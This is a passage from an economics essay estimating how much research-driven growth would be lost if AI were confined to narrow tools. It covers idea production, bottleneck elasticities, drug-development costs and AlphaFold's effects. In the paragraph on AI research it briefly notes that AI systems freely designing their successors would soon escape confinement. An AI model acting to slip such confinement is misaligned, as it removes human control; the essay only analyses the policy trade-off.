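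Capital deepening is a bigger problem for the argument. Erdil and Barnett treat it as a separate source of growth, but firms buy new machines partly because someone has invented better ones. In the standard growth model, if capital receives a third of income, each point of TFP growth eventually adds another half a point of growth through investment. Research's contribution then rises from 0.4 points to 0.6, which is closer to a third of labour productivity growth than a fifth. Most growth still comes from other sources, so their conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin.

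They then compare elasticities, meaning the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity is about 0.6 for labour. They think it is around a fifth of that for research, though it could be about 0.3 if research were responsible for all TFP growth. A 10% increase in labour would then raise output by about 6%, and a 10% increase in research would raise it by about 3% at most. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. They recommend automating the work the economy spends most on, which is ordinary work.

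Nevertheless, Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology that could fully automate R&D, and that people used for nothing else, would probably add "at least a few percentage points to economic growth per year". That would be a transformation, since the American economy normally grows by about 2% a year.

The concession, though, concerns an AI system that can do everything a researcher does but that people keep out of other work, so it does not quite apply to confining AI to narrow tools. Anyone who quotes the "few percentage points" as the benefit of narrow tools assumes that they can replace the whole research workforce, which is very close to assuming a general agent.

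They judged whether abstract reasoning alone would be enough for each of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, taken from an official survey of occupations. It was enough for six, such as writing papers and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The other four included handling toxic materials and examining tissue samples. They found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. By the time AI can do every task in these research jobs, they argue, it will already be able to do most other jobs. The judgements date from early 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at long computer tasks, so more of the planning and analysis would count as automatable today, but tasks such as examining tissue samples still require physical work.

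### From research effort to productivity

How much a given increase in research would add depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this for the whole American economy and for particular cases such as computer chips, crops and medicines. Their 2017 working paper reports that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 21st century, while TFP growth did not rise. Growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41. It halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

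They describe this with an idea production function:

g = a·R·A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of TFP, R is research effort, A is the level of TFP and a is a constant. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep productivity growing at the same rate forever. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of TFP, and get 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published version. If β is 3.1, the same research effort produces about one-ninth the growth rate once TFP has doubled.

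Suppose that TFP is growing by 0.9% a year, close to the recent American average, and that research effort would otherwise stay constant. Then AI tools multiply effective research, meaning research effort adjusted for the help that researchers get, by some number m. Solving the equation gives the level of TFP after t years, relative to today:

A = (1 + β × 0.009 × m × t)^(1/β)

Without AI, m is 1, and TFP after 20 years is 1.154 times its present level. With 1.5 times as much effective research, TFP is 1.217 times its present level, about 5% higher than without AI. With ten times as much, it is 1.836 times its present level, about 59% higher than without AI.

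The table gives the gains over the path without AI. Its last column assumes that research produces only half of TFP growth, as Erdil and Barnett believe. On that assumption, the same historical rise in research produced only half as much growth, so the β for the research-driven half must be twice as large.

| Effective research | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run | After 20 years, if research explains half of TFP growth |
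|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | +3% | +5% | +14% | +3% |
| 2 times | +7% | +10% | +25% | +5% |
| 4 times | +18% | +27% | +56% | +12% |
| 10 times | +42% | +59% | 2.1 times | +26% |

The first two rows fairly describe a useful scientific tool, and their gains are small given the excitement about such tools. If AI multiplied all research by two to four, as free design did for output in the laboratory example, TFP would be 10% to 27% higher after 20 years. Achieving the gain in the last row would require tools that also overcome most other limits on research, including the supply of experiments.

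These are also gains in TFP rather than income. Higher TFP makes investment more worthwhile, so income eventually rises by more than TFP. With capital earning a third of income, a TFP gain of 59% would roughly double income per person once the extra factories and other capital had been built.

All the gains in the table come from a single increase in research, which raises the level of productivity but does not permanently speed up its growth. With ten times the research, TFP growth jumps to 9% a year, then falls to 2.4% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty, as the easier ideas run out. The advantage over the path without AI averages about 3.5 percentage points a year in the first decade and just over one point in the second. Erdil and Barnett's "few percentage points" are therefore consistent with the equation, but only for about a decade. In the equation, discoveries also raise productivity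 immediately. The long lags that Fieldhouse and Mertens found would delay much of the first decade's gain until the second.

A lasting increase in growth requires research effort that keeps rising. In the long run, the growth rate of TFP equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. If AI doubled effective research every year, TFP would eventually grow by about 22% a year.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that governments should prepare for this kind of future. They consider a century of technological progress taking place in a decade, and expect it to more than double average incomes, though perhaps not within the decade, because new technology takes time to spread. In the equation, that much progress in ten years would take about 75 times today's research effort. They also expect abundant AI and robot labour to raise incomes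 dramatically further, and confinement would give up this further gain even if narrow tools somehow delivered the rest.

### How reliable is β?

The equation looks more precise than the evidence behind it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that it is hard to fit to real data, partly because it is often unclear which research to count. (Better lamps, for example, came partly from research on electric generators.) They report that a model with a measure of research effort often fits the data no better than one that assumes research has no effect. I take this as a sign of poor data, since it would be very strange if research did nothing, but it means that a β of 3.1 comes largely from the form of the equation.

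*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It matched American patents to all private firms with employees over about 45 years, whereas earlier work had relied mostly on companies listed on the stock market. Across all firms, patents per dollar of R&D have risen since the 1970s. When a firm increased its R&D spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and 0.48% by the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also continued to grow faster, but there was a decline in the part of firms' growth that patents did not explain.

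If Fort and colleagues are right, something other than a shortage of ideas has been slowing growth, perhaps regulation, weaker competition or slower copying between firms. The standard method's estimate of β would then be too high, because it attributes the slowdown to a shortage of ideas. A lower β would make scientific tools much more valuable. With β at 1, roughly what Bloom and colleagues find for the sales of listed companies, ten times the research would leave TFP about 137% higher after 20 years instead of 59%. But whatever has been slowing growth could also slow the spread of discoveries made with AI. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, and AI may soon make them less reliable by making applications very easy to write.

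With 1.5 times the research, the 20-year gain is modest under all three assumptions: about 3% if research explains only half of TFP growth, 5% in the main example and 8% if β is 1. With ten times the research, the gain ranges from 26% to 137%, so the argument about β matters mainly for very powerful tools.

### The same AI labour in research or elsewhere

Many people in the AI industry nevertheless expect scientific progress to be AI's main benefit. Epoch AI cites Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy", and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who expects its effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, puts biology and neuroscience at the top of his list of benefits. All three run companies that sell AI, and Erdil and Barnett complain that nobody has supported this view with rigorous economics.

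Amodei's (2024) predictions for medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* are about "powerful AI". He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, gives instructions to people and directs experiments, with millions of copies running at once. Because this is a general agent, his predictions cannot be used to estimate what narrow tools would do. If anything, they suggest that confinement could lose much of the medical benefit as well as the gains in office work.

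The claim that research comes first is still stronger than Erdil and Barnett's elasticities make it look, because research employs so few people that multiplying it takes relatively little AI. On their figures, R&D labour is about a twentieth of all other labour, so raising it tenfold would take as much extra work as raising other labour by 45%. With an elasticity of 0.6 and no extra capital, 45% more labour would raise output by about 25%. The tenfold increase in research would raise TFP by 26% to 59% after 20 years, and by more later. The same amount of AI labour therefore does at least as well in research, provided that people are willing to wait and that laboratories and equipment keep up.

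The wait and the need for equipment are real disadvantages. A country with general agents could also put the first of them into research and then keep adding others to ordinary work, until these far outnumbered the agents research could absorb. Ten times as much labour would raise output about fourfold at the same elasticity, although that calculation ignores the bottlenecks that appear when σ is below 1. A richer economy can also pay for more research. Erdil and Barnett are probably right about the total value of AI, even if research is the best use for the first agents.

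Critics of Erdil and Barnett's essay also object that the past is a bad guide, because earlier automation left the thinking to people. Training a scientist takes more than 20 years, and even then the scientist can concentrate for only a few hours a day. AI might remove that limit. The objection is reasonable, but it does little to support confinement, because a narrow tool leaves a person in charge of each project, which keeps most of the limit in place.

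Another objection does support the case for narrow tools. In much of research, the best idea matters more than the average one. A program that proposes ten compounds may be very valuable even if only one is excellent, provided chemists can tell which one, whereas a surgeon who does excellent work only one day in ten is dangerous. Narrow tools could therefore be valuable in science well before AI is reliable enough for most jobs. Their value depends on how much time and money it takes to rule out the bad proposals.

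AI research differs from other research because better AI could do more of the work that produces better AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this loop with a fixed supply of computing power and human labour. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough and also becomes more efficient at those it already does. Fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. The acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations that use values drawn from recent trends. Erdil and Barnett had considered it unlikely because AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. Confinement would probably rule out this acceleration, since AI systems that could freely design their successors would soon no longer be confined. Analysts who expect the acceleration should therefore estimate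 a considerably larger loss from confinement.

### What GDP misses

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Amodei chose his areas for their potential to improve people's lives directly, while Erdil and Barnett are writing mainly about output. A cure for a common cancer might add very little to GDP. It would let some people go back to work, but it would also end spending on the old treatments, and many of the patients would be retired. GDP has other gaps too. Jones and Summers point out that official price indices can miss improvements in products, and that one country's GDP leaves out the benefits its discoveries bring to other countries.

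Economists value longer life by looking at how much money people will accept for a small increase in their risk of death, or pay for a small reduction. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Ten thousand workers would together receive an extra $10 million, and on average one more would die. If a typical worker has 40 years left to live, this comes to $250,000 for each year of life. In a country where income is $80,000 per person, that is about three times a year's income.

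Suppose better medicines raise healthy life expectancy from 80 years to 84, a gain of 5%. If each extra year is valued at three times annual income, the gain is worth about 15% of a person's lifetime income. It is worth less to young people who give little weight to the distant future, and more to someone who is already ill. With these illustrative numbers, the four extra years are worth three times as much as the 5% rise in productivity that 1.5 times as much research would bring in 20 years. Almost none of the value of those extra years would be counted in GDP.

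Health is the benefit that depends most on research and least on automating offices and shops. A narrow tool that only sped up medicine could therefore keep a much larger share of AI's total value than its effect on output suggests. An estimate that counts only GDP will tend to overstate the share of the benefit lost to confinement, as long as narrow tools can produce the medicines.

But medical research has diminishing returns too. Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life gained per clinical trial halved about every 12 years for cancer as a whole and every 10 years for heart disease. Cancer research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so a new method can reverse the trend for a while. Curing one disease also adds a limited number of years, because many of the people it saves are old and soon die of something else. Giving everyone four extra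 years would take progress against several major diseases.

General agents would also make the health gains more valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people become much more willing to pay for longer life as they get richer, because each extra year has more in it to enjoy. If agents doubled incomes, each person would value the same four years more than they do today.

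## Can cheap thinking replace experiments, equipment and data?

Ten times as much effective research would leave productivity about 59% higher after 20 years, if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate. But a country can't get ten times the research just by doing ten times as much thinking. Suppose a team wants a drug that binds to a malfunctioning protein. It needs hypotheses about which molecules might work, experiments, instruments, data from earlier work, and analysis of the results. Someone also has to judge which protein is worth pursuing and when to give up. AI can already supply many of the hypotheses and much of the analysis. The value of that help depends on how far good thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, instruments, data and judgment.

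### A model of research with bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the bottleneck model to a single project or field. A research team divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. How much AI speeds up progress then depends on the share of research tasks machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones measures bottleneck strength with a parameter θ, which is related to the elasticity of substitution by σ = 1/(1 − θ). His main examples use θ = −1, or σ = 0.5.

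In one of them, wages take two-thirds of the research budget and machines take the other third. Machines then become infinitely productive at everything they already do. The team no longer needs to spend anything on those tasks, so it moves the money to the tasks that people do. Progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − 1/3)^(−1/(1−σ)) = (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25

This is the same formula as for free tasks whose inputs move elsewhere. Even a speedup of 2.25 times is too high for AI alone, because much of the non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the non-wage tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

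AI can also take over tasks that people do now. The table uses Jones's formula for a field where machines do half of all tasks at the start, with the same budget shares and σ = 0.5. Each entry is the initial speed of progress relative to today's.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
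| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

AI speeds up research much more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the ones it already does. However intelligent it is, it can't produce a tenfold speed-up until it takes over about half of people's tasks. This is a problem for the idea that millions of AI geniuses in a data centre would transform every science, because they couldn't speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks require physical work. The larger numbers in the table are also upper limits, because they assume that equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges improves as much as AI does.

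A narrow tool usually belongs near the top of the table. Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, which made an enormous difference to one part of drug design but didn't speed up the whole process very much. If a tool made a task that takes 2% of the research budget free, the formula would give a speed-up of about 4%. A large collection of tools could move a field further down the table, but people would still have some tasks to do, because under confinement they would direct the work.

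Jones has some evidence for σ = 0.5. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found σ below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. However, they estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, not between machines, and a weak team member may affect research differently than a shortage of microscopes does.

Bottlenecks can also apply twice, first within each field and then across the whole economy through Baumol's cost disease. A large rise in overall productivity therefore requires faster progress in most fields. Jones suggests that pure mathematics and software design could speed up enormously, while drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly because so much of their work is experimental.

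He proposes measuring the task share field by field. A 2025 test called PaperBench divided the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks, and the best AI system at the time could do 21% of them. That score is out of date, but researchers could use the same method in chemistry or medicine. Until they do, anyone who applies the model to those fields has to guess the task share, which is its most important input.

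### AI as a better way to search

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, are more optimistic about what a tool can do. They think of science as a search through a huge number of possible combinations, such as all the molecules that might bind to a protein. AI helps by predicting which combinations are worth a closer look. They divide the work into four stages and multiply them together:

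scientific productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

In the drug example, the "designs" term is the chance that a molecule chosen for testing will work, and the "tests" term is how many molecules a scientist can test in a month. Because the terms multiply, making that chance ten times higher makes the process ten times as productive, even if the laboratory stays the same size. This corresponds to σ = 1, so the ceiling in Jones's model does not apply.

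The multiplication makes sense as long as most tests fail. If one molecule in 1,000 works, a laboratory that can run 1,000 tests a year will find about one a year. If AI raises the success rate to one in 100, the same laboratory will find about ten, so better thinking has replaced nine out of ten experiments per discovery. But each discovery still needs at least one test, so once every test succeeds, only more laboratory capacity will help. Thinking may therefore replace experiments easily at first but hardly at all later. A molecule that binds well can also turn out to be poisonous, and chemists may learn that only from further tests.

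A lack of data also limits this kind of search. Agrawal and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis's three conditions for a problem AI can solve: a vast number of combinations, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a good simulator. Protein structure prediction met all three. Many scientific questions have no clear measure of success, or concern something researchers have observed only a few times.

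In those cases, they argue, scientists still need human judgment. They describe a study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan that started from the finding that a defendant's face helps predict whether a judge will order detention before trial. An algorithm altered photographs of defendants in ways that made release more likely, and people then described the altered faces as better groomed and fuller. The algorithm had found a pattern that nobody would have spotted in thousands of photographs, but people had to turn it into a hypothesis.

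If human judgment is irreplaceable, confining AI to narrow tools loses less benefit, since people would have to direct the research anyway. But Agrawal and colleagues assume without proving that human judgment will remain irreplaceable for roughly the next ten years, and they allow that AI may eventually match it.

Judgment could also become the bottleneck. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a worker who keeps improving a design until they can't think of another improvement. A worker who spots the next improvement 50% of the time will make one improvement on average, while one who spots it 90% of the time will make nine. A tool that doubles the value of each improvement is therefore worth nine times as much to the second worker. Good tools make this kind of judgment more valuable, so a shortage of people who have it matters more.

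*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the time people spend directing AI. If one decision in ten needs a person, the work can go at most ten times faster, even if AI makes the other decisions instantly. People also have to check results. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Computers can do the checking in some fields, but confirming an answer doesn't show which question to ask next. Liang's model covers only mental work, and laboratory time would slow research further. The model also assumes that the AI does not learn during a task, which may not be true of better agents.

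### Estimates from factories and laboratories

These models differ mainly in their value for σ, here the elasticity of substitution between thinking and the other things research needs. Nobody has measured exactly this elasticity, but there are several estimates of similar ones.

The best-known estimate of σ is Oberfield and Raval's, which is about 0.7 between workers and machines in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which used this figure as a guide to AI research because it knew of "no good estimate" for that field. The figure is a weak guide because replacing a welder with a robot is very different from replacing an experiment with a better idea.

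Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, study research directly, using American data from 1968 to 2019. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research capital and research labour is 0.7 to 0.8. They measure research output by patent applications, and research capital by adding up each year's investment and assuming that 15% of the stock wears out annually. The results are largely similar when they measure output by breakthrough patents or by productivity adjusted for quality.

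They conclude that researchers need more and better equipment to find ideas, although ideas themselves have not become harder to find. If so, a country could speed up research by paying for more laboratories, with or without advanced AI. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), a US Census Bureau working paper, similarly attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour. Its estimate of σ also suggests a value below 1.

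These studies count computers as research capital, even though computers do some of the thinking. Part of the substitution they measure is people handing their calculations to computers, so σ between thinking and physical experiments might be lower than the 0.75 between people and capital.

### Why the estimates for AI companies disagree

AI research needs no chemicals or patients, but researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computation. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They estimated how the ratio of computation to staff changed with the price of computation relative to wages.

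Their two estimates differ widely. If the input is computation, σ is 2.58, so thinking replaces it easily. If the input is experiments close in size to the company's largest models, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

Both answers come from the same change in the companies' research spending, in which the share spent on wages fell and the share spent on computation rose. A unit of computation was getting much cheaper relative to wages, so its growing share points to a σ above 1. But the largest models were growing so quickly that a full-size experiment was getting more expensive relative to wages, so if computation is measured in full-size experiments, the same growing share points to a σ below 1. Which answer is right depends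 mainly on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments each company could run, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Another estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computation in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, cites that figure and calls the results on σ inconclusive.

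Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem by estimating how much AI improves AI research overall, whatever the bottlenecks are. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computation if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9% and say it is increasing. This estimate is rough, but it includes the time that researchers spend waiting for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress kept accelerating in about half of the simulations. The model includes the computation that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computation for their experiments, so it may overstate the likelihood of acceleration.

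Adding AI researchers could also create organisational problems. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that methods for dividing up research have usually improved fast enough to keep up with the supply of researchers. They might not keep up if that supply suddenly grew a thousandfold. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

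### Which values would make confinement costly?

The next table shows how much research output would rise if thinking became more plentiful while the supply of experiments and equipment stayed the same. In every row, thinking accounts for two-thirds of research spending, the share Jones uses for wages, so the rows differ only in σ. Real shares differ between fields.

| σ | Source of the estimate | 2 times the thinking | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
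|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | AI companies, counting full-size experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Research teams, median field | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 13 |
| 0.75 | American R&D, 1968–2019 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 27 |
| 2.58 | AI companies, counting computation | 1.6 | 6.2 | 54 | No limit |

Doubling the amount of thinking raises output by 50% to 60% in every row but the first, so σ hardly affects the benefit of a modest tool, though it almost entirely determines the benefit of a huge increase in thinking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that narrow tools double the thinking in research and general agents multiply it by 100. Research would then go about twice as fast with agents as with tools at σ = 0.5, about six times as fast at 0.75, and about 33 times as fast at 2.58.

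If ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, TFP after 20 years would be about 5% higher with tools and 19% higher with agents at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, it would be about 6% higher with tools and 56% higher with agents. Economists would call the inputs complements at both values, but the loss from confinement is more than three times as large at 0.75 as at 0.5.

If σ is close to zero, confinement loses almost nothing in research, as long as agents only think. It would lose more if agents could also build and run laboratories, because a low σ makes extra experiments extremely valuable. The calculation also keeps the amount of equipment fixed for 20 years, which is too pessimistic. Governments and companies would probably buy more equipment once good hypotheses became easier to produce, which would raise the gains from both tools and agents.

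### A field without laboratories

Mathematics needs almost no physical inputs, so it is the closest example of what thinking could achieve alone. If people now do all the work in such a field and AI makes 90% of it free, Jones's formula with σ = 0.5 gives initial progress 100 times as fast as today's. If AI makes 99% of the work free, progress is 10,000 times as fast. By contrast, if laboratory work takes half of a drug development budget and gets no cheaper, progress can be at most four times as fast, even if AI does everything else for free.

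Most of that gain comes from automating the last few tasks. If people kept doing even one small task themselves, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, it would limit the gain from automating the rest.

Checking results is less of an obstacle in mathematics than in most sciences. According to *AI in Science*, Lean, a program that checks proofs, is arguably already a reliable tool for reviewing mathematical work. But no program can certify that a drug is safe by checking the chemist's reasoning.

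The amount of mathematical progress lost to confinement depends on whether a system built only for mathematics could do as well as a general one. The immediate economic loss would probably be small either way, since few proofs lead directly to a product. Software is also mostly mental work and is more valuable, although its users still have to find out whether it does what they need. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent based on a language model, which found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. A rule against agents might forbid such a system even for a bounded task.

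### Choosing better experiments

Outside mathematics, thinking may be most useful for avoiding wasted experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe how AI researchers could do this by selecting and designing their experiments more carefully, and by using small experiments to improve large ones.

If researchers can accurately predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth the size, a company that can afford only one full-size experiment can run a thousand small ones instead.

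In estimating that σ is near zero, Whitfill and Wu treat the benefit of small experiments as fixed. If AI became better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, companies would get more useful experiments from the same computation. Progress could then speed up even with σ at zero, and confining AI to narrow tools could lose some of that gain.

AI research is an unusually favourable case, though, because its experiments run on computers, where an AI system can read the results directly. Experiments on living cells are slower, and a surprising result may just come from a contaminated sample. The savings must also shrink eventually, since even perfect judgement can't eliminate every experiment, and a new drug still has to go through clinical trials.

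Even so, better judgment is worth most where experiments are expensive. If better choices doubled what biologists learned from each experiment, a laboratory that could run only 100 experiments a year would learn as much as it now does from 200. A narrow tool might provide the same advantage for one familiar type of experiment, such as choosing which molecules to test. It is less likely to do so for open-ended problems, where a good choice may depend on knowledge from several fields. General models might therefore reduce the number of experiments a discovery needs even before they can run experiments themselves, which weakens the argument that a shortage of laboratories justifies confinement.

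## What has happened where scientific AI tools are already used?

Biology and medicine are the best fields for checking these models against experience, because researchers there have used AlphaFold 2 widely since its release in 2021. If the bottleneck argument is right, researchers should get much more done at the steps the tools handle, while the number of new treatments changes much less. That is roughly what has happened so far, although five years is a short time in medicine.

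### One drug from target to patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, a protein that seems to cause or sustain a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it over several years and test it in animals. Human trials follow in three phases. According to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000.

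AI supplied both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, reports that it went from looking for a target to having a candidate ready for preclinical tests in about 18 months, instead of the usual four to six years. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The first Phase 3 patient took the drug in September 2026, and that trial will treat about 320 patients for a year at 47 Chinese centres. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, so Phase 3 alone would take about twice as long as the discovery stage did.

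The table shows how typical this is. The times, success rates and costs are estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010, and the last column is a rough judgement. The cost per approved drug includes failures: about 4.6 drugs have to enter Phase 2, at $40 million each, for every one that reaches patients.

| Stage | Years | Chance of moving on | Cost per attempt | Cost per approved drug | Do AI tools shorten it? |
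|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 | 80% | $1m | $24m | Yes |
| Picking the most promising | 1.5 | 75% | $2.5m | $49m | Yes |
| Refining them into a drug candidate | 2 | 85% | $10m | $146m | Partly; chemists still make and test compounds |
| Animal and safety tests | 1 | 69% | $5m | $62m | Slightly |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | $15m | $128m | Hardly |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | $40m | $185m | Hardly |
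| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | $150m | $235m | Hardly |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 91% | $40m | $44m | Hardly |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% overall | | $873m | |

If AI made the first three stages instant and free and changed nothing else, a drug would take 9 years instead of 13.5, and the cost per approved drug would fall by 25%, to $654 million. Trials now seem to take longer than the table shows. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval, which would make the total 16 years and the time saved 28% of that.

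The saving looks bigger to an investor, because money spent on discovery is tied up longest. When Paul and colleagues add a return of 11% a year on that money, the cost per drug rises to $1,778 million and the discovery stages account for 38% of it. The FDA puts the Phase 3 success rate at 25% to 30%, much lower than the rate in the table. Using the FDA's rate more than doubles the cost of a drug, but discovery's share before the 11% return is added stays at about a quarter, because a drug that fails in Phase 3 also wastes the money spent on discovery and earlier trials.

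Instant discovery would save between a quarter and two-fifths of the time and money needed to develop a drug. That is well worth having, but the time saving would mostly be a one-time gain. Each drug would arrive 4.5 years sooner, and after that the number of new drugs each year would rise only if companies put more candidates into trials. If they spent the entire 25% cost saving on more trials, the same budget would produce a third more drugs.

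### What AlphaFold changed

Two evaluations of AlphaFold 2 seem at first to conflict. *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson, 2025) follows individual researchers, comparing those whose work builds on AlphaFold 2, judging by citations, with other structural biologists who had similar earlier careers. Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab, where Ampudia Vicente and Richardson work, kept control of the methods.

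Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, look at the field as a whole and then at individual proteins. The protein analysis, which is the cleverer design, compares how research grew before and after 2021 on proteins that already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out and on those that did not. Biologists learned little from the predictions about the first group but a lot about the second. Only about 8% of the proteins in the main curated database had an experimental structure at the time.

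| Outcome | Change | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted by AlphaFold users | +45% to 49% | Other structural biologists | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Papers by AlphaFold users | +2.5% | Other structural biologists | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a paper | About double | Other structural biology papers | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
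| Chance that clinical articles cite a researcher's work | No clear change | Other structural biologists | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Experimental structures from the whole field | Almost no change | The years before release | Hill and Stein |
| Papers on proteins without an earlier structure | +16% to 25% | Proteins that already had one | Hill and Stein |
| Early drug tests on those proteins | No clear change | Proteins that already had one | Hill and Stein |

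AlphaFold's users submit about 45% more structures, yet the field's total has barely moved, partly because users are a minority. Papers that cite AlphaFold 2 account for about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024. Even if the tool caused the users' whole 45% increase in output, the total would be only about 7% higher, which is hard to see in noisy data. Well-funded and ambitious laboratories also probably adopted the tool first, so some of the increase may not be due to AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot rule this out.

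It is more surprising that experiments have continued at all, since solving one structure can cost $100,000 or more and take months or years, while AlphaFold's predictions are free. Hill and Stein give two scientific reasons. About 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold places "very confidently" are in the wrong position. The program also typically predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule is attached. Another explanation they mention is that structural biologists want to keep doing the work they trained for.

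Scientists did change how they do the experiments. They usually interpret X-ray data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, but before 2021 many unusual proteins had no similar protein with a known structure. By the end of Hill and Stein's data, when scientists solved one of these unusual proteins from a starting structure, that structure was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time. Predictions and experiments have therefore been complementary inputs so far, as the bottleneck models assume.

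AlphaFold also widened the range of proteins that biologists study. The gap in research growth between the two groups of proteins reached 35% to 40% by 2024. Because this figure is relative, some of it may come from scientists moving away from familiar proteins, and total research may have grown by much less.

The result for drugs is weaker evidence than it might appear, because Hill and Stein count only published tests of whether a molecule binds to a protein, and companies never publish many of theirs. The margin of error is also wide enough to hide a useful increase. Still, if drug companies had mainly been waiting for AlphaFold, some sign of an increase should have appeared within three years. Hill and Stein doubt that the lack of a clear increase is because biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine, since an American government programme estimates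 that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think the missing input is knowledge of what these proteins do in disease, which takes long experiments on cells and animals. Such research on the newly predicted proteins is growing quickly, so the drug tests may follow later.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

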